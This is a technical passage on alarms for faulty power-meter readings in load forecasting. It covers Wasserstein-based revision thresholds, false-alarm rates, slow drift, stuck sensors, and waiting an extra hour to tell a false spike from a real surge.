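For the process with the factor of 0.8, 99% of ordinary W1 values for revisions from two hours ahead to one hour ahead are below 2.06 megawatts, and 99.9% are below 2.63. The table gives the chance that a single false reading sets off the alarm if the forecaster treats the reading as real.

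| Reading too high by (MW) | Threshold 2.06 MW | Threshold 2.63 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

With hourly forecasts, the lower threshold causes about seven false alarms a month per meter, and the higher one about nine a year. If a 10-megawatt fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, about one alarm in eleven is a real fault at the lower threshold and one in two at the higher. An operator with 500 meters would still get 12 false alarms a day at the higher threshold. The rule in the hurricane study, which flags values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, would cause more false alarms than either threshold, about 16 a month per meter.

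Real surges also set off the alarm, as do holidays the model doesn't know about. Retraining the model changes the size of its ordinary revisions, so the threshold must be re-estimated. Past revisions may also include old disruptions, which would raise the threshold. *Beyond recency and magnitude* addresses a similar problem in records of forecast errors. Its method removes one past error at a time, measures the effect on the error distribution with a Wasserstein distance, and discards errors with a disproportionate influence. In an inventory simulation, the method met the service target with 5% to 23% less stock than other methods. For an alarm, though, discarding large but ordinary revisions would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

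The alarm will miss faults that develop slowly. If a meter drifts by 0.1 megawatts an hour and the model follows the recent level, each revision is only about 0.1 megawatts larger than it should be, but after four days the readings are almost 10 megawatts too high. Comparing each forecast with one made several days earlier would help, if the model forecasts that far ahead. A stuck sensor makes revisions unusually small, so detecting one requires a separate alarm for long runs of small revisions. In this process, only about 1 in 4,000 stretches of 12 ordinary revisions falls entirely below the median.

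Waiting for one more reading can help distinguish a false spike from a real surge. Suppose the meter jumps by 10 megawatts two hours before the hour of interest, and ignore ordinary noise and the narrowing of the forecast. The forecast for that hour rises by 6.4 megawatts. If the jump was false, the next reading is back to normal and the forecast falls back by 6.4 megawatts. If it was real, the next reading is still 8 megawatts above average and the forecast doesn't change. The divergence index over the three forecasts, with W1 as the distance, is 6.4 in the false case and zero in the real one. An operator who has to buy power immediately may not be able to wait the extra hour. A meter that stays 10 megawatts too high for several hours will also look much more like a real surge.
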